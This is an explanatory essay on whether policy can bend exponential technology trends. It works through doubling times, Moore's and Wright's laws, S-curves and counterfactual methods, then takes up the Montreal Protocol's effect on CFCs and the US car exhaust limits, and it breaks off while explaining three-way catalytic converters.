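# Can policy bend an exponential technology trend? The historical record and AI

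## What would count as bending an exponential trend?

Some technologies improve or spread by a roughly constant percentage each year. The number of transistors on a chip grew this way for decades, the price of solar panels has fallen this way, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish has recently grown this way. Governments and industries have sometimes tried to change such trends. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, countries agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigeration and spray cans.

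Bending a trend here means using policy to change its course from what it would have been without the policy. People often assume that no law or treaty can do much against an exponential trend. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by "stopping" or "slowing" a technology, since these words can refer to quite different things.

### Exponential trends and doubling times

A quantity follows an exponential trend when it grows or shrinks by the same percentage in every period. Something that grows 7% a year doubles about every ten years. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth gives an estimate of this interval, called the doubling time.

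If a quantity doubles every T years from a starting value of y₀, its value after t years is y = y₀ × 2^(t/T). Taking base-2 logarithms gives log y = log y₀ + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T. Each doubling adds 1 to the logarithm, whether the quantity goes from 1 to 2 or from one million to two million. An exponential trend is therefore a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, and a change in the growth rate is a kink in that line.

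Not every technology has such a line. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compared three ways of making electricity. The price of solar modules had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, halving about every six and a half years. The price of coal, after inflation, had fluctuated for 150 years without any long-term trend, and nuclear power had become two or three times more expensive.

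### Moore's law and Wright's law

The best-known exponential trend, Moore's law, began as a forecast about chips. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, the engineer Gordon Moore (1965) noted that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component was doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. Researchers have since extended "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) points out that this version makes progress "inexorable", because progress depends only on time and not on anything people control, such as research spending.

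Wright's law dates from 1936, when the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright plotted the cost of airplanes against the number already built and found that each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by about the same percentage. For solar panels the cut is about 20% per doubling, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, and over four decades the price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, fitted the same kind of curve to Boeing's B-17 bomber and found that labor hours fell 27.9% per doubling.

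Under Moore's law, cost depends only on time, so a government that halves production doesn't change the trend, whereas under Wright's law, cost depends only on cumulative production, so a government that halts production also halts the trend. It is usually hard to tell from the data which law holds, because when production grows exponentially, cumulative production does too. Every doubling then takes the same number of years, and both laws predict the same steady decline in cost. For example, if cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production and each doubling takes two years, cost falls about 10.6% a year, which is a straight line when cost is plotted on a log scale against time. Nagy and colleagues tested both laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind.

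To separate the effect of production experience on costs from that of a time trend, researchers need a case where production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used American arms production during the Second World War, when military needs determined demand. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to production experience and to a time trend that would have continued anyway.

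That is an average, and individual products varied a lot. Ford's M-20 armored car kept getting cheaper to build after its monthly output collapsed in 1944. At Boeing's Seattle plant, Mishina's figures show that labor per B-17 rose from a low of 15,316 hours in August 1944 to 21,357 by December, as the plant cut back. So a limit on production can plausibly slow a technology's improvement, but probably won't stop it. The evidence is better for the opposite policy, expanding production, because the wartime data mainly record the effects of a huge surge in orders.

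### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Nothing grows exponentially forever, and many quantities follow an S-curve, in which growth speeds up, passes a turning point, then slows toward a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve, whose proportional growth rate is k × (1 − y/L), where y is the current level, L the ceiling and k the initial growth rate. The quantity still grows at 99% of its initial rate when it is at 1% of the ceiling, and at 90% of that rate when it is at 10%. With ordinary noise in the data, nobody could distinguish the early part of the curve from a pure exponential.

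*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half of their ceiling. Even perfect data from below that point can't show where the ceiling is. Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to place the turning point too close to the present. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent peak while production kept rising. A July 2020 paper predicted that COVID-19 would stop at 14.12 million infections, but the count was at least ten times that by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote.

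A curve may flatten after a new law only because it has reached its ceiling. But skeptics of the policy usually can't show from the earlier data that the curve was about to flatten anyway.

Long exponential trends often consist of several S-curves in a row. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on genomics and computing, describes Moore's law this way, with each new invention taking over as the last one runs out. Progress can stall between two inventions and then jump. According to AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, optical fiber capacity did this because one generation of cable needed three simultaneous changes before it would work. If a government had restricted fiber optics just before the stall, the restriction would have appeared to cause it.

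### Four quantities that a policy can change

"The technology" is not one number. A policy may act on any of four quantities, and cars make a convenient illustration:

- The capability frontier is the best performance that any existing version achieves. For cars, one measure is the land speed record.
- Deployment is how much of the technology people produce or use, such as the total miles they drive.
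- Harm per unit is the damage that each unit of use does, such as grams of pollutant per mile.
- Access is who can get hold of the technology. Driving licenses restrict it.

A policy can change one of these without changing the others. A driving test keeps some people off the road but doesn't make engines cleaner, and a limit on exhaust doesn't affect the speed record. Judging any attempt to bend a trend therefore requires establishing which of the four changed. When people say regulation "worked" on a technology, they are often right about harm per unit but wrong about the frontier.

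Total harm is deployment multiplied by harm per unit, so growth in deployment can cancel out a reduction in harm per unit. Suppose a rule makes a one-time 90% cut in pollution per mile while driving grows 3% a year. Total pollution drops to a tenth of its old level, then climbs back in about 78 years. If driving doubled every year, pollution would return to its old level in a little over three years.

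The four are also not fully independent. Under Wright's law, a cap on deployment also slows the fall in cost, which may in turn slow work on better versions. The frontier also needs a stated measure, because a policy could hold back one of a computer's speed, storage, size or price while engineers improved the rest.

### Delay and slower growth

Two policies could slow a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. One stops all growth for the first six months and then lifts the restriction. The other permanently lengthens the doubling time from one year to two.

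| Years after the start | No policy | Six-month pause | Two-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 23 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 724 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 741,455 | 1,024 |

The six-month pause leaves the quantity lower by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of 2) at every later date, and every later milestone arrives six months late. Growth resumes at its earlier rate, so on a logarithmic chart the new line runs parallel to the old one. The longer doubling time gives a line with a shallower slope, and the lag keeps growing. It is five years after one decade and ten years after two. By year ten the quantity has reached 32 instead of 1,024.

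After one year, though, the two policies give the same number, so early results cannot show whether a policy has delayed a trend or slowed it.

A one-time cut in the level of a quantity delays its growth. If growth continues at the same rate, a quantity that is halved returns to its previous level after one doubling time, and one that is cut by 90% returns after about 3.3. Such a cut is a large achievement if the quantity doubles every twenty years, but it brings only a short delay if the quantity doubles every few months. A short delay may still be worth having if people use the time well.

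The time lost to the pause is also permanent in the table, but it might not be in practice. While a technology is on hold, its inputs can keep improving, and this unused potential, or overhang, could allow a sudden catch-up once the restriction ends. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found almost no examples. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly changed between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Once someone put a jet engine in a car, the record rose extremely fast for two years, but it did not quite return to its old trend.

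Farmer and Lafond's statistics fit with this, because a model in which every shock permanently shifts the path forecast costs better than one in which costs return to a fixed line. Neither finding is decisive, because ordinary price shocks are not bans, and governments so rarely impose and then fully lift a complete ban that there are few chances to observe a catch-up.

Growth rates do change without any policy. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth in chip complexity since 1959 into its parts. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines about 32. The remaining factor of 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less space, and there was little space left to save. Moore therefore expected the doubling time to go from one year to about two by the end of the decade. That is the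 same change as in the table's last column, and it came from engineering limits. If a government had taxed chips in 1975, the slowdown could have been wrongly credited to the tax.

### What would have happened anyway

The imaginary chip tax shows why a chart with the policy's date marked on it proves little. A policy's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, known as the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it. Two methods recur in studies of technology policy, and both base the estimate on places that did not adopt the policy.

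Difference-in-differences takes the change in the place with the policy and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar place without it. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2020) cites David Card and Alan Krueger's study of fast-food jobs in New Jersey after the state raised its minimum wage, which used neighboring Pennsylvania as the comparison. The subtraction removes the effect of any recession that hits both states equally.

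The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the policy, the two places would have changed by the same amount. For exponential trends, the result can depend on whether that change is measured in plain units or in logarithms. Suppose two countries both double their use of a chemical, one from 100 tons to 200 and the other from 10 to 20, and the first passed a law that had no effect. Comparing the changes in tons gives 100 − 10 = 90, so the law seems to have added 90 tons. Comparing the changes in logarithms gives zero, which is correct. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) warn in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that trends which are parallel in plain units will generally not be parallel in logarithms, and vice versa, so researchers need a reason for choosing one over the other.

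They list other conditions that technology policy easily breaks. The policy must have no effect before it starts, but firms that see a ban coming may stockpile or switch early. It also must not affect the comparison group. A manufacturer that redesigns its product for one strict market may sell the new design everywhere, which makes a successful policy look weaker than it was. Researchers usually check whether the two places followed parallel trends before the policy. The check is worth doing, but Roth and colleagues note that it often lacks the statistical power to catch a problem.

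When no single place is similar enough, researchers can use the synthetic control method, which builds the comparison from a weighted average of several places without the policy. They choose weights that are zero or more and add up to one, so that the average matches the place under study as closely as possible before the policy began. The gap that opens afterward is the estimated effect. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller applied this method to a large tobacco-control program that California adopted in 1988. They estimated that the program reduced deployment, in the terms above, with Californians buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person per year by 2000 than they would have without it.

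Both methods need a place that the policy did not reach. A treaty that nearly every country signs leaves no such place, and a capability frontier is usually a single worldwide number, so there is nothing to compare it with. The remaining option is to extend the old trend and see whether events departed from it, but the record of S-curve forecasts shows that such projections can be wrong. Farmer and Lafond made forecasts for 53 technologies using only the data available at the time, then measured the errors at each forecast horizon. The errors grow with the horizon, and trends occasionally break for reasons unrelated to policy. A departure from the old trend is therefore good evidence that a policy bent it only if the departure is larger than the errors forecasters make when no policy has intervened.

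## Did the Montreal Protocol cause the fall in CFCs?

CFC production fell by more than 80% within a decade of the Montreal Protocol's signing. Some economists think the treaty caused little of this fall, because the main producers were ready to make the cuts anyway. Every country has joined the treaty, so there are no non-members to compare with. The best available test compares chemicals instead, and it suggests that the treaty mattered a lot, though probably less for the first, easy cuts than for the complete phase-out that followed.

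### CFC production before 1987

CFCs are molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They came into commercial use in 1928 as refrigerator coolants, replacing toxic or flammable fluids, according to the economist Eugenie Dugoua's *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023). They were stable and cheap, and manufacturers soon used them in spray cans, foams and air conditioners, and to clean microchips. Producers' figures show that output of the two main compounds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, grew about 13% a year from 1960 to 1974, doubling every five or six years, and had reached about 800,000 tons a year by 1974.

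In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs were breaking down ozone in the stratosphere. Ozone there absorbs ultraviolet light, so losing it would mean more skin cancer and cataracts. CFC production fell about 14% the next year, before any national ban. There was a recession, many American consumers stopped buying aerosol sprays, and firms such as DuPont took CFCs out of their spray products to protect their public image. The US, Canada, Switzerland and Scandinavia did not ban CFC aerosols until 1978. Dugoua points out that these bans cost almost nothing because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants already existed.

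By 1982 production of the two compounds was about a quarter below its 1974 level. But the other uses kept growing, so production then rose about 6% a year and was back at its 1974 level by 1987. Getting rid of most aerosols had therefore delayed the trend by about thirteen years without ending it.

Regulation stalled in the meantime. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to freeze the remaining uses, but industry blocked the proposal. An administration hostile to regulation took office in 1981. The next year a report from the National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat to ozone was smaller than scientists had thought, and opponents of regulation in Congress used it. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, an "ozone hole" that nobody had predicted.

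### What the treaty required

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol in September 1987. They agreed to freeze CFC production and consumption and then cut both in half by 1998. Later meetings in London and Copenhagen tightened the targets and extended the controls to more chemicals.

| Agreement | Target for rich countries | Target for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
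| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut by 1998 | The same cut, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 | Complete phase-out by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 | Complete phase-out by 2010 |

Members also had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. They stopped buying CFCs from non-members and later stopped selling to them. They threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs, even if the goods didn't contain any. Electronics exporters had reason to worry, since their factories probably cleaned circuits with CFCs.

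Poorer countries got money as well as time. The London meeting set up a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching. The fund still operates, and members agreed in Kigali in November 2026 to add $695 million to it, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

Dugoua calculates from UN data that CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade, an average of about 15% a year, which halves the total about every four years. If production had instead grown 3% a year from 1987, by 1997 it would have been a third above its 1987 level and about seven times the actual level. By 2022 countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty bans, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

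In the previous section's terms, this is a change in deployment. People kept using refrigerators and air conditioners as the use of CFCs collapsed, but each appliance did much less damage to the ozone layer than before.

### The case that the cuts were coming anyway

The sceptical argument starts with a point the economist Scott Barrett made in 1994. No world government can force countries to keep a treaty, so a treaty survives only if each member is better off inside it than outside. Barrett's models imply that large treaties form when cuts are cheap relative to their benefits. In that case, countries would have made most of the cuts without a treaty, so the treaty changes little.

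American estimates from the time fit this theory well. The EPA estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefit at more than $1 trillion even if no other country took part, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. On these estimates, the United States had good reason to cut CFCs alone.

In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler studied the CFC emissions of 61 countries between 1986 and 1989, before the treaty's limits had begun to bind. Many had already cut by more than the treaty required, and richer countries had generally cut more. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the treaty mostly formalized cuts that countries were willing to make voluntarily. But countries signed the treaty in the middle of this period, and a firm that expects a ban in a few years may well start replacing CFCs before it takes effect. In these data, an early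 response to the treaty looks the same as a voluntary cut.

DuPont had about a quarter of the world CFC market. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* recounts that the company identified a substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Around the time the Protocol was signed, it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". On this account, technology made the treaty possible, and DuPont supported regulation because it had substitutes to sell.

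But a patented substitute was not necessarily one that could compete with CFCs. Historical research cited by Dugoua shows that manufacturers stopped working on substitutes around 1981. They expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and without regulation nobody would have bought them. Cuts also looked expensive, since a 1983 estimate suggested that merely holding production at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500% to 1,000%. Production was still growing 6% a year right up to 1987, which would be odd if the market had been about to abandon CFCs by itself.

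The politics were also less certain than Barrett's theory suggests. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the outcome remained in doubt until the last minute. Two events unrelated to the state of research on substitutes helped the treaty's supporters. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled the treaty's opponents in his administration. In Europe, leadership of the talks happened to pass from the United Kingdom, which opposed controls, to countries that wanted them.

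### A game with ten countries

A small example shows both why Barrett's theory is persuasive and how the trade restrictions could overcome the problem it describes. Suppose ten identical countries each decide whether to cut CFCs. A cut costs the country that makes it 3 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each receives 10 at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 7. But whatever the others do, a country's own cut brings it only 1 and leaves it 2 worse off, so no country cuts and each ends up with zero.

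Some of the countries could sign a treaty and agree to drop it if it stops being worthwhile. Four members would each receive 4 and pay 3, for a gain of 1. If one of them left, the other three would only break even and would have no reason to continue, so the country that left would lose its gain too. A fifth country has no reason to join, because it gets 4 by staying out and would get 5 − 3 = 2 by joining. The treaty therefore stays at four members, and the ten countries together gain 28 when they could have gained 70.

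If a cut cost only 0.5, all ten countries would make it without a treaty. So when every country joins a treaty, that may be a sign that the cuts were cheap, and sceptics interpret the Montreal Protocol this way.

It may also be a sign that countries stood to lose a lot by staying out. In this game, a country does better by joining if outsiders lose more than 2 in trade. That loss presumably depends on how many of the country's trading partners have joined. In the last column below, an outsider is assumed to lose 0.5 for each member.

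| Other countries in the treaty | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out | Gain from staying out, with trade losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 4.5 |

With four members, a fifth country does equally well by joining or staying out. With five or more, any country still outside does better by joining. There are therefore two stable outcomes, no members or all ten, and the difficulty is getting the first few countries to join together. The protocol addressed this by taking effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. All the rich countries ratified between April and December 1988, so any country that had not joined faced restrictions from the world's largest markets.

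Barrett's work partly supports the sceptics, but in later work, which Dugoua cites, he argued that the trade restrictions solved the problem of enforcement. The game does leave out the important fact that members also lose when they refuse to trade. A threat works only if outsiders believe that members will carry it out. But companies that had to give up CFCs at home had good reason to want foreign competitors shut out.

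### Did the treaty lead to new substitutes?

If the sceptics are right that substitutes were ready before 1987, the treaty should have had little effect on the amount of research into them. Dugoua (2025) tested this prediction in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.

Chemists knew roughly where to look for substitutes. A replacement had to resemble a CFC closely enough to work in similar equipment, but contain less chlorine. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Dugoua listed 14 such molecules, 12 of them from a 1988 report on possible replacements, and searched for their names in about 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles.

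The comparison group came from a list of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. Dugoua chose the 28 chemicals whose patent and article counts had the most similar trends before 1987, then used difference-in-differences.

Before the treaty, an average of 5.4 patents a year mentioned each substitute. From 1988 to 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected from the comparison, an increase of almost 400%. The number of articles rose by more than 500%. Dugoua also ran a version of the analysis suited to proportional changes and got similar results.

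These figures overstate total new research because about 40% of the patents mention more than one substitute and so are counted more than once. For a second estimate, Dugoua counted each patent once and built a synthetic control from the pollutants, matched to the substitutes as a group up to 1985. This gave 84 additional patents and 49 additional articles a year, increases of about 135% and 180%. These lower estimates are probably safer to quote.

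Patent filings rose gradually after the treaty was signed. The rise became statistically clear in 1989 and was still going on in 1992, which is what one would expect if firms started the work after the treaty. If they had already made their discoveries and were keeping them secret until a treaty created a market, filings should have jumped right after the signing and then dropped back. Secrecy would also have been risky, since several companies were working on the same molecules and any of them could have patented first. DuPont's 20 or so applications may well have included some finished inventions, but they are few compared with 84 additional patents a year for five years.

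The sceptics have a point that the molecules were already known, since some had appeared in patents in the 1930s. Their claim that the molecules were ready to use is much less convincing. HCFC-22 was already being made on a large scale, but it was too toxic for many uses. Companies still had to work out how to make the others cheaply, test their safety, and redesign equipment around them.

Some evidence counts against another possible explanation, that consumers were demanding change. Dugoua found that patents rose about as much for substitutes that did not go into consumer appliances as for those that did. The public was not especially alarmed either. In an American poll taken the winter after the signing, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, according to Dialogue Earth.

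It is harder to separate the treaty's effect from that of the science. In March 1988 scientists established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Even without a treaty, a chemical company might have concluded that its own government would soon restrict CFCs, and started looking for alternatives. The comparison with benzene and formaldehyde can't separate the two effects, because news about ozone didn't affect those chemicals. Dugoua's estimate also includes the effects of the London and Copenhagen amendments and the national laws that put them into effect. It is best read as the combined effect of the ozone agreements, plus some unknown contribution from the science.

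### From a 50% cut to a complete phase-out

The first cuts were easy because companies could leak less, recycle more and use CFCs more efficiently, and some uses had simple replacements. In 1988, for instance, US regulators approved HCFC-22 for making fast-food packaging. These changes needed little new science, and they are the main reason production fell so quickly at first. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning was much harder, and a complete phase-out was impossible without new chemicals for those uses.

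Dugoua argues that the 1987 target reflected what industry thought it could manage with enough research. Because the target was binding, companies did the research, which lowered the expected cost of going further and allowed governments to agree on stricter targets. The ten-country game shows how this might work. A country gains by joining when the trade loss is greater than the cost of a cut minus the country's own benefit, or 3 − 1 = 2. If research brings the cost down to 2, a trade loss of just over 1 is enough. A penalty that was barely sufficient for the first cut can then support a deeper one.

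This is plausible, but the patent data don't prove it. The rise in patents was only just visible when countries met in London in 1990, and the scientific evidence against CFCs had become much stronger since 1987. Both probably contributed to the decision to phase out CFCs completely.

Countries have since restricted the substitutes for CFCs as well. HCFCs still contain some chlorine, so countries agreed to phase them out. HFCs contain none, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so countries agreed to limit them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), even though demand for air conditioning is growing rapidly.

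### The ozone layer without the treaty

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which nobody controlled CFCs and production kept growing 3% a year. By 2020 that world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. The polar ozone holes lasted all year. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

The 3% growth rate is a modest assumption, about half the rate of the mid-1980s, but the simulation cannot show that production would have kept growing. If the United States and a few other countries had cut CFCs without the Protocol, the damage would have come later. It would probably still have come, because any country that kept growing its production at 3% a year would have doubled it about every 23 years, and the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades.

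A comparison with the recent past needs less guesswork. The Antarctic ozone hole reached 10.5 million square miles in September 2026. In NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency's report on that year's hole, Newman estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at the peak they reached in 2000. If those chemicals would have kept accumulating after 2000 without the treaty, the treaty reduced the hole by at least that much.

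### The illegal CFC-11

Under the treaty, countries report their own production, and no international inspectors visit their factories. By 2010 reported production of CFCs was close to zero. Then in 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues announced that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had been before 2012. Annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tons, or about 25%. Old refrigerators and foams leak CFC-11, but they could not easily explain an increase this large, so somebody was almost certainly making it again.

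Scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators from an environmental group found foam manufacturers there who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal production. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 level. Scientists never found the source of the rest of the increase.

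The damage seems to have been small. The 2019 modeling study *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the extra emissions had hardly affected the ozone layer by then. It projected that recovery would be delayed by about two years if most of the new CFC-11 had gone into foam, which releases the gas slowly, and producers took another ten years to stop.

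The violation went on for several years before anyone reported it, a long time for a treaty with almost universal membership. But scientists detected it from atmospheric measurements alone, and production then fell quickly. Future violations might be harder to detect. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

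### Recovery so far

CFC production can stop within a few years, but the gases already in the air take decades to disappear. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment, the latest published in full, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NASA now expects the Antarctic hole to recover in the 2070s, according to Cassella's *Earth's 2026 Ozone Hole Was One of The Largest in 48 Years* (2026). The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

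The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. At its worst in 2025, the hole had an ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, over a quarter smaller than the 1990 to 2010 average, according to WMO (2026). A year later, the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements. NOAA attributes its size that year to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica.

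The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, or feedstocks, for making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that this use would decline and that only about 0.5% would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that feedstock use grew 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% now escapes. If current rates continue, they expect these emissions to delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. Their measure of recovery is evidently stricter than the one behind the official date of 2040.

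The exemption also provides a rough comparison, which is useful because every country joined the treaty and none can serve as a control. Unrestricted use of these chemicals grew 163% in 24 years, a rising exponential trend of about 4% a year, while the restricted uses fell almost to zero. The comparison is imperfect because some of the feedstocks go into making HFCs, and demand for HFCs grew partly because of the treaty.

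## How did exhaust limits produce cleaner cars?

In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by about 90% within roughly five years, before anyone had a proven way to do it. The industry missed the deadlines by years. But new American cars now emit over 99% less of these pollutants per mile than cars did in the 1960s, and the limits probably caused most of that fall.

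Cars became less harmful per mile, but Americans now drive about three times as far as they did in 1970. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, CFC production itself collapsed. The evidence that policy caused the improvement is better here than for CFCs, because exhaust limits took effect at different times in California and the rest of the country, and at different times for cars and light trucks.

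### A limit that carmakers could not yet meet

Carbon monoxide is a poisonous gas that forms when fuel burns incompletely. Hydrocarbons in exhaust are mostly unburned fuel, and nitrogen oxides form when engine heat makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. In 1952 the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit discovered that hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from cars contribute to smog.

Car buyers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust, since other people breathed most of it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls. The settlement barred them from sharing research on emissions. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, this created an "information vacuum", so regulators had to find out for themselves what was technically possible.

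California limited carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from 1966 models onward, and the federal government followed in 1968. Manufacturers met these early limits by adjusting their engines. The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year than the 1970 limits allowed. They also required nitrogen oxides to fall 90% from their 1971 level by 1976.

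This was a technology-forcing rule, a standard that existing technology could not meet. Manufacturers could choose how to meet it, but they faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that didn't, which was more than most new cars cost. The one exception Congress allowed was a one-year suspension of the 1975 limits, which the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant if companies had tried in good faith and the technology still wasn't available.

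### The lawsuit and the delays

Lee Iacocca, then an executive at Ford, claimed the standards could stop American car production. In spring 1972 Volvo and four American manufacturers asked for the one-year suspension. The EPA had data on 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which the limits had to hold. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused anyway. The agency had adjusted the companies' data for factors such as lead in the fuel and wear on the equipment, and concluded that the companies had not shown that meeting the limits was impossible.

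The American companies appealed, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges rejected the manufacturers' argument that "available" technology had to exist already. The EPA could predict progress, but it had to show that its predictions were reliable. The judges also thought that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one, because by their figures 28% of American workers outside farming depended on the car industry.

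In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the delay, but with interim limits. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter limits than the rest of the country if the EPA grants it a waiver. Ruckelshaus used this rule to introduce catalytic converters, devices that clean exhaust after it leaves the engine, on all new cars sold in California, about 10% of the national market. The decision, printed in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), shows that the main worry was that companies mass-producing converters for every model at once might run short of parts or build the converters badly. Starting in California gave companies a year to learn how to produce them.

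More delays followed. In June 1975 President Ford asked Congress to keep the existing standards until 1981, which the White House argued would save fuel and avoid possible health risks from the converters (*Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975). In 1977 Congress postponed the deadlines again and relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides. The table gives the limits for new cars in grams per mile, from *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023).

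| Model years | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any limits (actual emissions) | 8.2 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 1972–74 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| *Original target for 1975–76* | *0.41* | *3.4* | *0.4* |
| 1975–76 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981–93 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 1994–96 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 2007–16 | 0.10 | 3.4 | 0.14 |

Hydrocarbons reached the original target five years late, carbon monoxide six years late and nitrogen oxides eighteen. Still, the interim limits were a large step. According to a 1975 statement in the Congressional Record, progress with the first converters had reached 83% of the final goal.

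### Converters, unleaded gasoline and Honda's engine

A catalytic converter contains a large surface coated with precious metals, which speed up reactions in the exhaust without being used up. In the converters of 1975, carbon monoxide combined with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, and hydrocarbons became carbon dioxide and water. These converters removed little of the nitrogen oxides, which have to lose oxygen to become harmless.

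The three-way converter, which most manufacturers adopted by 1981, deals with all three pollutants. In one of its reactions, nitric oxide gives up its oxygen to carbon monoxide:

2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

But too much oxygen in the exhaust blocks this reaction, while too little leaves carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons unburned. The engine therefore has to mix about 14.7 pounds of air with each pound of gasoline and stay within what the U.S. Department of Transportation called "a narrow window of operation" around that ratio. A sensor measures the oxygen in the exhaust, and a computer keeps correcting the fuel supply. Volvo first sold this system in California, on 1977 models.

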